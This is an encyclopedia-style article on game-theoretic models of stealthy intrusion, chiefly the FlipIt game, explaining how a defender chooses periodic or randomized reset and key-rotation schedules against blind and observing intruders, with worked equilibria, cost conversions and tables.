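# Game-theoretic models of stealthy intruders and periodic defender resets

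## Hidden compromise and the rules of FlipIt

Game-theoretic models of stealthy intrusion describe a contest for control of a computer system between its defender and an intruder who can take over unnoticed. The defender can retake the system at any time by resetting it, such as by changing a password or rebuilding a machine, but every reset uses resources and the intruder can always return. Researchers use the models to work out how often a defender should reset, at what intervals, and whether to announce the schedule. The best-known model is FlipIt, a two-player game that four cryptographers published in full in 2013. In a second family of models, Stackelberg games, the defender commits to a policy first and the intruder responds to it.

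Companies usually repair a system after they find something wrong with it. Resetting a system that shows no sign of trouble makes sense only if the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety, as it is against a patient intruder. In *FlipIt*, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) had in mind what the security industry calls advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded teams with specific objectives who direct their attacks by hand and leave few traces so that they can stay for a long time. They cite the head of the Information Assurance Directorate at the US National Security Agency, who said that the agency assumes parts of its own systems are already compromised. A defender who makes the same assumption has a reason to reset systems on a schedule, as well as when there is evidence of an intrusion.

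The word "reset" covers any action by which the defender tries to take a system back, whether or not the defender knows of a compromise. Some resets replace a secret. A new password locks out anyone who had learned the old one, but somebody has to think it up and remember it. In key rotation, a key-management service issues new cryptographic keys at intervals, so that a thief who copied last month's key cannot use it on this month's traffic. Other resets replace software. Reimaging a physical computer means wiping it and reinstalling everything, which takes a technician's time and leaves an employee without a machine. A virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software on shared hardware, is far easier to reset. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues point out in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* that an administrator can restore one from a clean stored copy in a couple of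 minutes. The most expensive reset is a system-wide campaign in which the defender patches every machine, changes every password and reinstalls the critical servers.

### From moving viruses to stolen keys

The idea of resetting on a clock comes from cryptography. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, studied a network in which an intruder can control only a limited fraction of the machines at any moment but can move between them, and so may eventually have controlled every one. Earlier work had let the intruder corrupt only a limited set of machines over the system's whole life. In their scheme, defenders reboot any infected machine they find from a read-only copy of its software. Meanwhile, all the machines keep re-randomizing the pieces of secret data they hold and erasing the old pieces, so that whatever the intruder copied in one round is useless later.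 Ostrovsky and Yung had to assume that recovery keeps pace with infection, and they conceded that otherwise the intruder eventually takes over the entire network.

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) turned the second part into an efficient scheme. It was meant for secrets that the owner cannot simply replace, such as a master signing key, a medical record or a trade secret. In secret sharing, several servers each hold one share, and it takes a set number of shares to reveal the secret. An intruder with five years can collect the shares one at a time. If the servers renew their shares every week, the intruder has to break into enough of them within a single week.

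Renewal can change the shares without changing the secret. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three servers can recover it. The owner hides it as the height at z = 0 of the line 7 + 3z and gives the servers the heights at z = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. To renew, the servers jointly add a random line whose height at z = 0 is zero, say 5z, and their shares become 15, 23 and 31. The new line still has height 7 at z = 0. An intruder who copied the 10 from the first server before the renewal and the 23 from the second after it will draw a line through those two points and get −3. Herzberg and colleagues do the same with polynomials modulo a prime number, which lets the owner require more than two shares to recover the secret.

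Herzberg and colleagues have their servers renew on schedule whether or not anyone suspects a theft, an approach FlipIt later adopted. But they take the length of the period as given (a day, a week), and they still rely on detection to clean the servers, assuming that a misbehaving server is rebooted immediately. They do not ask how short a period is worthwhile when nobody detects anything.

That question gained some urgency in March 2011, when the security company RSA disclosed that attackers had extracted data on SecurID, its two-factor login product (Mohan 2011, *RSA Breach Notification*). A SecurID token displays a six-digit number that changes about once a minute. The token computes the number from a secret seed, so anyone who has the seeds may be able to compute the numbers too. eWeek's *RSA Warns SecurID Customers of Data Breach* said it was unclear whether the attackers had taken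 the seeds. Ten years later, some of those involved talked to *Wired*, and Ladkin (2021), summarizing their account in *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On*, wrote that a Chinese state actor had stolen them. Bowers and colleagues mention another attack in 2011, on the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, in which the attackers tried to use the data stolen from RSA. Three of the four people who devised FlipIt worked at RSA's research laboratory.

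The fourth, Ronald Rivest of MIT, presented the game that August in a lecture at the CRYPTO conference. Rivest (2011), in *Illegitimi non carborundum*, likened most cryptography to the Maginot Line. Cryptographic designers make good keys, distribute them properly and then assume that no adversary can steal them. Much research had allowed the adversary to steal part of a key, but Rivest thought this weakened the assumption only a little. He wanted models in which the intruder steals the whole key and the owner does not immediately notice.

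### The rules

In FlipIt, a defender and an intruder compete for control of one resource, which may be a single password, one computer, or a whole corporate network treated as a unit. Exactly one player controls it at any moment, starting with the defender. Time runs continuously and the game has no end. Either player may move at any time, and whoever moved last is in control. A player can make only finitely many moves in a finite stretch of time, and if both players move at the same instant, their moves cancel out. Every move has a cost to the player who makes it, even if it turns out to have been unnecessary. No move gives lasting protection, so a player can lose the resource a second after taking it.

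Neither player sees the other move. Van Dijk and colleagues illustrate this with two people who each have a control panel, hidden from the other, with one button and one light. Pressing the button takes the resource. The light flashes only if the other player had it; otherwise the press was wasted. Pressing the button is the only way to find out who was in control. Rivest calls a move that changes the owner a "flip" and a move that changes nothing a "flop". A player becomes less certain who controls the resource as time passes since his last move, so some flops are unavoidable.

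A player's score up to a given time is the time spent in control minus the cost of the moves made so far. Dividing the score by the elapsed time gives an average, and the player's benefit is the value of that average in the long run:

β = γ − k × α

Here γ is the share of time for which the player controls the resource, α is the player's rate of moves (per day, say), and k is the cost of one move, written k0 for the defender and k1 for the intruder. Strictly, the benefit is the lower limit of the average as time goes to infinity, because the average may not converge. A benefit near 1 means that the player holds the resource almost always and has very low move costs. A player who never moves has no costs and so gets a benefit of at least 0, but moving too often can bring the benefit well below 0.

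In a 60-day example of how FlipIt is scored, each defender move deducts the equivalent of 3 days of control from the defender's score, and each intruder move deducts the equivalent of 5 from the intruder's. The defender resets every 15 days, starting on day 0.

| Day | Who moves | In control just before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defender | Defender | Play begins |
| 5 | Intruder | Defender | Intruder takes control |
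| 15 | Defender | Intruder | Defender takes it back |
| 21 | Intruder | Defender | Intruder takes control |
| 27 | Intruder | Intruder | Wasted move |
| 30 | Defender | Intruder | Defender takes it back |
| 45 | Defender | Defender | Wasted move |
| 50 | Intruder | Defender | Intruder takes control and keeps it to day 60 |

The defender controls the resource for 31 of the 60 days. Subtracting the equivalent of 12 days for its four resets leaves 19, an average benefit of 19/60, or about 0.32. The intruder controls the resource for 29 days, and subtracting 20 for its four moves leaves 9, an average benefit of 0.15. Together the players keep 28 days' worth of benefit, less than half of the 60 available, because the deductions for their moves total 32.

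The reset on day 45 gained the defender nothing and worsened the score by 3 days. Skipping the reset on day 30 would have saved the same 3 days but given the intruder another 15 days inside. A defender deciding whether to reset cannot tell these cases apart. The theory is therefore used to compare schedules by their long-run averages, and it is little help in judging whether any single reset was wise.

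### Turning money into time

The formula subtracts the cost of moves from a share of time, so the cost of each move must be expressed as a length of time. Real resets cost money, and dividing a move's price by what a unit of time in control is worth to the player who pays converts that price into time.

Bowers and colleagues do this for a corporate e-mail account. They take the cost of a reset from a 2004 case study by the research firm Gartner, in which each help-desk call about a password reset cost a large beverage company $17.23 on average, and round it to $17. They assume the account is worth ten times the cost of resetting it every 90 days, or roughly $2 a day. The defender's move cost is then 17/2 = 8.5 days, so a reset is worthwhile only if it wins back at least 8.5 days of control that the intruder would otherwise have had. They base the intruder's cost of regaining access after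 a reset on a 2008 Symantec report, which found e-mail passwords selling for $4 to $30 on underground markets. At $2 a day, the intruder's move cost, k1, is between 2 and 15 days.

The $17 figure is better supported than the $2 figure because it can be traced to a company's records. The $2 is an assumption, and Bowers and colleagues say the numbers are for illustration. The result depends heavily on this assumption because the $17 is divided by it. If the account were worth $20 a day, the defender's move cost would fall from 8.5 days to less than one, and a reset that looked extravagant would be cheap.

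The e-mail example assumes for convenience that both players value the account equally, but the rules don't require this. Bowers and colleagues give another example in which the values differ, a company with 10,000 keys that protect its employees' documents. Rotating one key costs the defender about $1. An intruder who spends $10,000 on an attack and steals all 10,000 keys also pays $1 per key. The defender loses about $200 a year for each stolen key (a figure adapted from a survey of what data breaches cost companies per stolen record), while the intruder makes only about $4 a year from the documents each key protects. Dividing $1 by these yearly amounts gives a move cost of 1/200 of a year, or less than two days, for the defender and a quarter of a year for the intruder.

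Because each player divides by its own valuation, FlipIt is not a zero-sum game, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. The players' shares of time add up to one, but a year of control over one of those keys costs the defender $200 and brings the intruder only $4. Even if their valuations agreed, the game would not be zero-sum, because the money spent on moves goes to neither player. A defender's own potential losses are therefore a poor guide to how persistent an intruder will be. A system that would be ruinous to lose may be worth little to an outsider, or the reverse, so the defender has to estimate the two values separately.

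### Strategies and information

A strategy in FlipIt is a rule for how long a player waits before the next move, given everything the player has learned so far. The rule may involve chance. On a periodic schedule, for example, the defender resets at equal intervals but picks the time of the first reset at random.

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the highest benefit against a particular opposing strategy. In the sixty-day example, an intruder who knew that the resets fell on days 0, 15, 30 and 45 would have moved immediately after each of them. Those four moves would have given it control for nearly the whole period and a benefit of about 0.67, compared with 0.15 for the intruder in the table. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In some equilibria of FlipIt, the defender's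 benefit is zero.

A strategy is strongly dominated if some other strategy earns the player more whatever the opponent does. Resetting the $17 account more often than once every 8.5 days on average is strongly dominated by never resetting it. The frequent resets would cost more than the account is worth even if no intruder ever appeared, while a defender who never resets it cannot lose money. Once both players rationally discard their dominated strategies, more strategies may be dominated in the smaller game that remains, and van Dijk and colleagues get several of their results by this kind of elimination.

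Which strategy is best also depends on what a player can find out about the opponent. Van Dijk and colleagues distinguish these cases:

| What the player learns | When | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | Non-adaptive |
| The opponent's average rate of moves | Before play | Rate of play |
| The opponent's rule for spacing moves, but not the random draws | Before play | Knowledge of strategy |
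| When the opponent last moved | On each move | Last move |
| Every move by both players so far | On each move | Full history |

A blind intruder learns nothing during play about when resets happen, but may know the defender's rate beforehand. An observing intruder learns the time of the last reset with each move. Advance knowledge adds little for an observing intruder, who can estimate both the rate and the spacing rule from the resets observed during play. If the defender draws each interval independently from one fixed distribution, the full history adds nothing further, because only the time of the last reset affects when the next one happens.

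In practice the intruder often knows more than the defender about who is in control. Someone who has stolen a password can detect a reset by trying to log in, and someone who eavesdrops with a stolen decryption key can easily tell when the key has changed. A defender who changes a password usually doesn't learn whether anyone else had it. The gap is smaller with signing keys, because the owner may notice an odd-looking forged signature and realize the key was stolen.

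Accounts of FlipIt differ on which version is standard. In Rivest's lecture, a move in the basic game reveals all previous moves. In the 2013 paper, a move reveals nothing useful by default, which rules out even the flashing light in the paper's own illustration. This difference changes the results, especially for periodic schedules, which can work against an intruder who learns nothing from moving but fail badly against one who sees past moves.

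### What the formula takes for granted

An eviction is a reset, or a set of resets, that leaves the intruder with no access. Basic FlipIt treats every reset as an eviction. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a variant in which a move succeeds only with some probability, and another in which the players choose between low-effort and thorough moves. In the second variant, patching a machine removes an intruder who came in through a published flaw, but only reinstalling its software removes one who used a flaw that the defender could not yet patch. A real intruder may also have several footholds, which are separate means of access such as a stolen token and an implant on a host. A reset that closes one foothold may leave the others open.

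The formula also gives every day of control the same value. This assumption fits an intruder who wants continuing use of a system, for instance to read mail as it arrives. It fits the RSA theft poorly, because the thieves would still have the seeds after the company cleaned its servers. Van Dijk and colleagues recognize this limit and offer FlipIt as a model of advanced persistent threats in which the intruder seeks persistent control rather than a one-time mission.

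Finally, both players know both move costs before play begins, and a blind player with no advance information must choose its rate from these costs alone. The costs also stay constant, although van Dijk and colleagues allow that a move might cost more the longer the opponent has been in control, as it would if an entrenched intruder were harder to remove. Assuming that costs are known seems tolerable for the defender's cost, since a company can time its rebuilds and count its help-desk calls. The assumption is much shakier for the intruder's cost, k1. A defender may find a market price for a stolen password, but k1 also depends on what a day inside the system is worth to an intruder the defender doesn't know.

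## Setting a reset rate when the intruder cannot see the schedule

The periodic game is the simplest version of FlipIt that gives a defender a reset rate. Each player moves at fixed intervals, starting at a random time, and learns nothing about the other's timing during play. Each therefore chooses only how often to move. In *BG-FlipIn*, Jiao, Chen and Hong (2025) build on this version by adding an insider who may leak part of the resource. They start from the periodic game because it resembles regular defensive checks and keeps the formulas simple.

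### How the rates divide control

Suppose the defender resets a server every 10 days and the intruder attacks it every 20. At most one attack can fall between consecutive resets, and the chance that one does is 10/20, or one half. An attack is equally likely to come at any point in the 10 days, so on average it gives the intruder 5 days of control before the next reset. The intruder therefore controls the server for an average of 2.5 days in every 10, or a quarter of the time.

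The same reasoning works for any pair of rates. Write α0 for the defender's rate of moves and α1 for the intruder's. If the defender moves at least as often as the intruder, then

intruder's share of time = α1/(2α0)

If the intruder moves at least as often as the defender, the defender controls the resource for a fraction α0/(2α1) of the time, and the intruder controls it for the rest. At equal rates, each player has control half the time. The shares depend only on the ratio of the rates, so if both players double their rates, their shares stay the same but their move costs double.

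These shares are averages over the random starting times, and a particular defender may be unlucky. With resets every 10 days and attacks every 20, each attack falls at the same point between resets as the one before. An intruder whose first attack comes a day after a reset will therefore control the server 45% of the time, compared with 5% if the first attack comes a day before a reset. Van Dijk and colleagues' remedy is for a player to draw a new random starting point at its 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th moves and so on. In the long run, this brings the player's actual benefit to the average.

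### The three equilibria

Moves cost something, so the defender has to weigh control against spending. When it moves at least as often as the intruder, its benefit is

β0 = 1 − α1/(2α0) − k0α0

More frequent resets reduce the loss to the intruder (the second term) but increase the spending (the third). The benefit is highest where the two are equal, at α0 = √(α1/(2k0)). Because of the square root, if the intruder attacks four times as often, the defender should reset only twice as often. If the intruder moves more often than 1/(2k0), the control gained from a reset is worth less on average than the defender spends on it, so the best response is never to reset. The same calculation applies to the intruder with the roles exchanged.

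Theorem 1 of the FlipIt paper finds the Nash equilibrium rates, which depend on who has the lower move cost. Expressed as intervals, with the resulting shares and benefits, they are:

| Move costs | Defender moves every | Intruder moves every | Intruder's share | Defender's benefit | Intruder's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k0 < k1 | 2k1 | 2k1²/k0 | k0/(2k1) | 1 − k0/k1 | 0 |
| k0 = k1 | 2k0 | 2k0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
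| k0 > k1 | 2k0²/k1 | 2k0 | 1 − k1/(2k0) | 0 | 1 − k1/k0 |

The player with the higher move cost always has a net gain of zero, because the player with the lower cost moves just often enough that each opposing move gains, on average, exactly what it costs. For example, when the defender resets every 2k1 units of time, an attack costs k1 and gives the intruder an average of k1 units of control.

Van Dijk and colleagues plot the case where each reset subtracts k0 = 1 from the defender's benefit and each move subtracts k1 = 1.5 from the intruder's. The defender resets every 3 time units, the intruder moves every 4.5, and the intruder is in control a third of the time. The defender is in control for the other two thirds, but resets subtract 1 unit in every 3, which leaves a net benefit of 1/3. The intruder's moves subtract 1.5 units in every 4.5, also a third, so its net benefit is zero.

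The defender does much worse when k0 = 2 and k1 = 1. It resets every 8 units of time while the intruder moves every 4, so the intruder controls the resource three quarters of the time. The defender's resets cost 2 every 8 units of time, which cancels the value of holding the resource for the remaining quarter. Its benefit is therefore zero, and it would do no worse by abandoning the resource. The intruder's benefit is 1/2. Jiao and colleagues get the same pair of rates when the intruder has the lower cost and it is not worthwhile for their insider to take part.

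In the first case, where a reset costs less than an intruder's move, the defender's equilibrium rate depends on the intruder's cost and not on the defender's own. If k0 falls from 1 to 0.5 while k1 stays at 1.5, the defender still resets every 3 units. The intruder slows from moving every 4.5 units to every 9, and its share of the time halves to a sixth.

The defender can therefore influence the ratio of the two costs. For the intruder to have control only 5% of the time at equilibrium, a reset must cost a tenth as much as an attack, with both costs measured in time. Bowers and colleagues advise defenders to lower the cost of resets and raise the cost of attacks. Virtual machines do the first. Splitting a key among several servers, so that a thief must control all of them to read it, multiplies the intruder's cost by the number of servers. Using three servers instead of one would raise k1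 from 1.5 to 4.5 and cut the intruder's share of the time from a third to a ninth, provided that the cost of a reset doesn't rise.

### Driving a blind intruder out

An intruder who attacks between two resets has control for half the interval on average. If the interval is shorter than 2k1, half of it is less than k1, and the average attack loses money. Attacking several times in one interval doesn't help, because a move made while the intruder is already inside gains nothing. The drop-out rate against a blind intruder is therefore

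α0 = 1/(2k1)

Above this rate, a rational intruder who learns nothing about the timing of resets does best by not playing. With k1 = 1.5, the defender exceeds this rate by resetting at intervals slightly shorter than 3.

Keeping the intruder out costs the defender about k0/(2k1) of the resource's value, so the defender still benefits as long as k0 is less than twice k1. Bowers and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the defender's move cost should be lower than the intruder's. That condition is right for an intruder who can observe resets, because the defender must move twice as fast to keep that intruder out. Their company with 10,000 document keys easily meets both conditions, because its move cost is less than two days and the thief's is a quarter of a year. Rotating each key slightly more than twice a year would make theft unprofitable for a thief who cannot see the schedule,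 and would cost about $2 per key per year.

Bowers and colleagues recommend the drop-out rate for resources so valuable that even a brief loss of control does great harm. Yet in the equilibrium with k0 = 1 and k1 = 1.5, the defender resets every 3 units, exactly at the drop-out threshold, and the intruder is inside a third of the time. A slightly faster schedule would make the intruder drop out and nearly double the defender's benefit, from 1/3 to almost 2/3.

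The faster schedule is not an equilibrium because the defender would not stick to it. With the intruder gone, resets are wasted, so the defender gains by resetting less often. Attacking then becomes worthwhile again, and the intruder returns. When the players choose their rates independently, therefore, no equilibrium keeps the intruder out permanently. A defender who can commit to a rate before the intruder chooses, as in Stackelberg models, does not have this problem.

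The equilibrium is also a weak forecast because the intruder has no incentive to choose its equilibrium rate. If the defender resets every 3 units, the intruder gets zero benefit whether it attacks every 4.5 units, attacks every 3, or stays away. The solution has it attacking every 4.5 units only because that rate gives the defender no reason to change its own. The defender's benefit is 2/3 if the intruder stays away, 1/6 if it attacks every 3 units, and 1/3 at equilibrium, and the theory gives little reason to expect 1/3 in particular.

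### Why equal spacing wins

So far the defender has reset at equal intervals because the periodic game requires it. Theorem 4 of the FlipIt paper shows that equal spacing also gives the defender the highest benefit among all schedules that have the same average rate and draw each gap independently from one fixed distribution. This holds against any intruder who plays periodically or also draws the gaps between moves independently from a fixed distribution.

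Irregular gaps between resets help the intruder because intrusions tend to begin in the long ones. Compare a defender who resets every 6 days with one who tosses a coin after each reset to choose a gap of 2 or 10 days. Both average one reset every 6 days. But the 10-day gaps take up five sixths of the time, so an intruder who arrives at a random moment will probably arrive in one of them. The intruder stays for an average of 4.3 days before the next reset, compared with 3 days under equal spacing.

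The proof compares the time since each player's last move, measured at a random moment. The player with the shorter time is in control. For a defender with average rate α0, the probability density of this time is at most α0 and never rises as the time increases. The defender wants as much of the density as possible at short times, because those are the most likely to be shorter than the intruder's. Since the density must integrate to 1, the best one is constant at α0 from 0 to 1/α0 and zero afterward, and among these schedules only equal spacing produces it.

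An exponential schedule, in which the time since the last reset says nothing about the time to the next, shows how large the penalty can be. Van Dijk and colleagues derive the intruder's share against such a defender as (1 − e^(−x))/x, where x is the number of resets per intruder move and the intruder moves periodically. Setting this beside the periodic formula gives:

| Resets per intruder move | Intruder's share, periodic resets | Intruder's share, exponential resets |
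|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 79% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 52% |
| 3 | 17% | 32% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% |

The row for 1.5 resets matches the example with k0 = 1 and k1 = 1.5. Switching to exponential gaps at the same rate would cut the defender's benefit by more than half, from 0.33 to 0.15. When the intruder moves rarely, the exponential schedule doubles the intruder's share, because a periodic defender resets half an interval after the intrusion on average, while an exponential defender takes a full average interval, however long it has been since the last reset.

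Van Dijk and colleagues prove this only for schedules with independent gaps. They leave open whether equal spacing is also best among all schedules that don't use feedback, including ones in which a long gap makes the next gap shorter. A result for a related game, in which both players have strict resource limits and the intruder can fully observe the defender, gives some support for the broader claim. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) proves that periodic defense in that game is a best response to attacks at independent random intervals, even among strategies that use feedback.

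The theorem also assumes that the intruder behaves the same way under each of the defender's schedules. It still holds if the intruder knows the defender's rate in advance. An intruder who also knows the spacing rule may attack at a different rate under each rule, and van Dijk and colleagues report that exponential resets then do better than periodic ones whenever k1 is less than twice k0. That range seems inconsistent with their own formulas, which at equal move costs give the defender a benefit of about 0.5 from the best periodic schedule and 0.13 from the best exponential one. The case for random gaps between resets is much stronger against an intruder who learns during play when resets happen.

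### When the intruder's cost is a guess

All of these rates depend on the intruder's move cost, k1, which the defender can rarely measure. Suppose the defender's move cost is 1 day of control and the intruder's is 20 days. A defender who knew k1 would reset at intervals just under twice that value, or just under 40 days, so a defender who has to guess k1 will reset at just under twice the guess. The outcomes below assume that the intruder learns the rate of resets but not their timing, and responds with the best rate of attack.

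| Defender's estimate of k1 | Reset interval | Intruder's share | Defender's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (ten times too low) | 4 days | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 days (half the true value) | 20 days | 0 | 0.95 |
| 20 days (correct) | 40 days | 0 | 0.98 |
| 40 days (twice the true value) | 80 days | 65% | 0.34 |
| 200 days (ten times too high) | 400 days | 84% | 0.16 |

Guessing low by a factor of two wastes some money on resets, but guessing high by the same factor lets the intruder control the system most of the time. This is because the intruder's share of control jumps at the drop-out rate. As soon as the interval exceeds 40 days, attacking becomes profitable, and the intruder's best response is to attack about as often as the defender resets, which immediately gives it control half the time. The damage comes from that response, since an intruder who knew only the move costs and kept to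 its equilibrium rate of one attack every 800 days would hold the system just 5% of the time against an 80-day schedule.

When resets cost little, a defender unsure of k1 should favor its lower estimates. But a lower estimate does not always shorten the equilibrium interval. The interval is shortest, at 2k0, when the two costs are equal, and it lengthens as k1 rises above or falls below k0. If the defender thinks attacks cost less than resets, the equilibrium formula gives fewer resets, because they win back too little to be worth much.

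The e-mail account that Bowers and colleagues use as an example falls on both sides of this turning point, since k0 is 8.5 days and k1 ranges from 2 to 15. If k1 is 15 days, the defender should reset every 30 days, and the intruder has the account 28% of the time. If k1 is 2 days, the equilibrium interval is 72 days, the intruder has the account 88% of the time, and the defender's benefit is zero. The ordinary variation in the price of a stolen password therefore determines whether the model recommends monthly resets or implies that resetting is hardly worthwhile. Both results assume that the thief cannot see when resets happen, which favors the defender, since a password thief can easily detect a reset.

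This dependence on k1 has led some researchers to stop assuming that the defender knows k1. Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra (2016), in *When to Reset Your Keys*, object that FlipIt requires details about the intruder that are hard to verify before the game starts, and have the defender learn a good interval from experience. In their model, the intruder attacks again right after every reset, and each attack takes a random time to succeed. The defender does not know the distribution of these times, but at each reset it finds out whether the attack had succeeded and, if so, when.

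The defender starts with a list of candidate intervals and repeatedly tries the longest, because the same observations let it calculate the loss from any shorter interval. It then removes the candidates that look clearly worse and repeats the process with the rest. Zheng and colleagues prove that the total extra loss, compared with using the best interval from the beginning, grows only logarithmically with the number of resets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) raises a similar objection, that players in practice seldom know all the payoffs, and trains a model to estimate the opponent's strategy and respond to it.

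A defender that learns from experience doesn't have to guess k1, but it needs data. Zheng and colleagues assume that the defender sees frequent compromises. They have in mind services such as Facebook, which by one 2011 count received about 600,000 logins a day from impostors and could pool what it learned across users. A single organization facing one patient intruder may confirm only a few compromises over a period of years, and a reset may not reveal that anyone was there.

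## Randomizing resets when the intruder can learn their timing

A password thief discovers a reset at the next login attempt, because the stolen password no longer works. *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game* (Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, 2013) argues that anyone who profits continuously from a system, for instance by regularly reading someone's e-mail, must know whether they still have access. Outsiders can often learn the reset schedule easily too, because every employee has to follow it. Bowers and colleagues point out that most organizations made their staff change passwords every 90 days. A thief who knows the period needs only one failed login to estimate when every later reset will come.

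People exploit predictable timing outside computing too. Inspectors visit US nursing homes unannounced but on a fairly regular cycle. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that the homes make less effort after an inspection, when another is unlikely, and more as the next one approaches. Patient survival rises and falls with this effort.

### Why a fixed period fails

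Van Dijk and colleagues study an observing intruder, who learns on each move exactly when the last reset took place. If the defender resets at a fixed interval δ, this intruder soon knows the time of every future reset and does best by moving immediately after each one. The defender has control briefly at the start of the game and almost never again. In the long run, the defender's benefit is −k0/δ, because each reset has a cost but gives it almost no time in control, and the intruder's benefit is 1 − k1/δ.

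In the earlier example with k0 = 1 and k1 = 1.5, resetting every 3 units gives the defender a benefit of 1/3 against a blind intruder but −1/3 against an observing one, in which case the defender would do better never to reset.

A fixed schedule still works if it is fast enough. An intruder who returns right after a reset has control for the whole interval, so returning stops being profitable only when the interval is shorter than k1. The drop-out rate is therefore

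α0 = 1/k1

which is twice the rate that drives out a blind intruder. Resetting this fast costs the defender k0/k1 of the resource's value and is worthwhile only if k0 is less than k1. In the example, the defender has to reset slightly more often than every 1.5 units and keeps a benefit of 1/3, compared with almost 2/3 against a blind intruder.

### Making the last reset uninformative

A defender that cannot reset at the drop-out rate can randomize the timing of its resets. Suppose the defender wants to reset a server every 30 days on average. Each morning it draws a number from 1 to 30 at random and resets the server if the number is 1. The chance of a reset tomorrow is the same whether the last one was yesterday or three months ago, so an intruder gains nothing by knowing the date of the last one. The exponential schedule is the continuous version of this procedure.

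Theorem 6 of the FlipIt paper shows what an observing intruder should do against an exponential schedule with an average of λ resets per unit of time. The intruder's situation is the same after every move, so the best waiting time is also the same after every move. It should therefore move at equal intervals or stay away altogether, exactly as it would if it observed nothing. If it moves at intervals of δ, its benefit is

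β1 = (1 − e^(−λδ))/(λδ) − k1/δ

The first term is the intruder's share of the time, and the second is its spending. A short interval wastes moves on a system the intruder already holds, while a long one leaves the defender in control for longer after each reset. Theorem 7 finds the best compromise, which satisfies

e^(−λδ)(1 + λδ) = 1 − λk1

This equation has no solution once λ reaches 1/k1, and the intruder then drops out. At any moment, the average wait for the next reset is 1/λ, so no move can win more control than that on average. If 1/λ is at most k1, no move makes a profit. The exponential schedule therefore has the same drop-out rate as the fixed one, but it differs at slower rates, where a fixed schedule gives the defender nothing.

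Theorem 8 finds the defender's best rate, given that the intruder will learn it and respond as in Theorem 7. Write z for the average number of resets per intruder move, which is λδ. When the defender is not trying to drive the intruder out, the best z is the smaller solution of

(e^z − 1 − z)/z³ = k0/k1

The defender's rate is then λ = (1 − (1 + z)e^(−z))/k1, the intruder moves every z/λ, and the intruder's benefit is e^(−z).

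If each move uses up the equivalent of 1 day of control for either player, z is about 0.622. The defender resets every 7.7 days on average and the intruder moves every 4.8. The intruder controls the system 74% of the time, and its net benefit is about 0.537 after subtracting 0.208 for its moves. The defender controls the system the other 26% of the time, but its resets use up half of that, leaving a benefit of about 0.126. This is a poor result for the defender, but no fixed schedule would give it any benefit, because the resets needed to drive the intruder out would use up the whole value of the system.

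Van Dijk and colleagues found that the defender's best policy changes abruptly when the ratio of reset cost to attack cost, k0/k1, falls below 0.854. Just above this value, the defender should reset about once every 5.5 × k1 units of time and let the intruder have control about 70% of the time. Just below it, the defender should reset at the drop-out rate, once every k1 units of time on average, and keep the intruder out. The defender's benefit is about 0.15 under both policies, because the more frequent resets cost about as much as the added control is worth.

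### Adding a minimum gap

The exponential schedule is wasteful because it often puts two resets close together. About one gap in five is shorter than a quarter of the average, and a reset that follows another so quickly seldom removes an intruder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* describes a tradeoff in which higher variance in the gaps makes resets harder to predict but less efficient.

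Van Dijk and colleagues propose a compromise, the delayed exponential schedule. After each reset, the defender waits for a fixed time Δ and then for a random, exponentially distributed time before resetting again. No reset can occur within Δ of the last one, but an observing intruder learns about a reset only by moving, and by then it is already in control. The information therefore only helps it avoid unnecessary moves. By Theorem 9, an intruder who finds that the last reset was less than Δ ago should wait until Δ has passed since that reset, and then for a further fixed time, before moving again. If the last reset was longer ago, it should wait only for the further fixed time.

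Van Dijk and colleagues have no formula for the resulting benefits, so they estimated them by simulation. They set k0 at 5 time units in nearly every run, played each game for 100,000 units and averaged ten games. For each ratio of costs, they searched a grid of waiting times and lottery rates, looking for the intruder's best reply to each combination.

| k1/k0 | Defender's benefit, exponential | Defender's benefit, delayed exponential |
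|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The gains are largest when attacks cost slightly more than resets. When an attack costs 1.5 times as much as a reset, both schedules drive the intruder out, but the exponential one needs a reset every 7.5 time units on average, and the delayed one needs a reset only every 13.6. The delayed schedule's interval is a fixed wait of 8 units plus a random wait that averages 5.6.

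The 0.63 is slightly optimistic. On that schedule, an intruder that strikes at a random moment has on average 7.9 units before the next reset, and a move costs it only 7.5. In continuous time it could still make a small profit from occasional attacks, which the simulation missed because it used whole-number time steps. Cutting the fixed wait from 8 units to just under 7 removes the profit and leaves the defender a benefit of about 0.60, still far better than 0.33.

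### An e-mail password

Bowers and colleagues apply the exponential schedule to the corporate e-mail account introduced earlier. They keep the same illustrative values, in which a reset costs $17 and control is worth $2 a day to either side. Against an observing thief, a defender who follows the usual 90-day policy has no control and loses about 19 cents a day, the cost of the resets.

Solving Theorem 8 for several password prices gives the following schedules.

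| Price of a stolen password | k1 | Average gap between resets | Thief returns every | Thief's share of the time | Defender's benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 2 days | 289 days | 35 days | 94% | $0.06 |
| $10 | 5 days | 115 days | 38 days | 85% | $0.15 |
| $18 | 9 days | 62 days | 41 days | 73% | $0.27 |
| $20 | 10 days | 10 days | never | 0 | $0.30 |
| $30 | 15 days | 15 days | never | 0 | $0.87 |

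Bowers and colleagues give a recommended gap of 66 days between resets for the $18 password, although their formula gives about 62. When the price rises to $20, the recommended gap falls to 10 days. The cost ratio is then just past the 0.854 threshold, so driving the thief out is slightly better than tolerating the intrusion.

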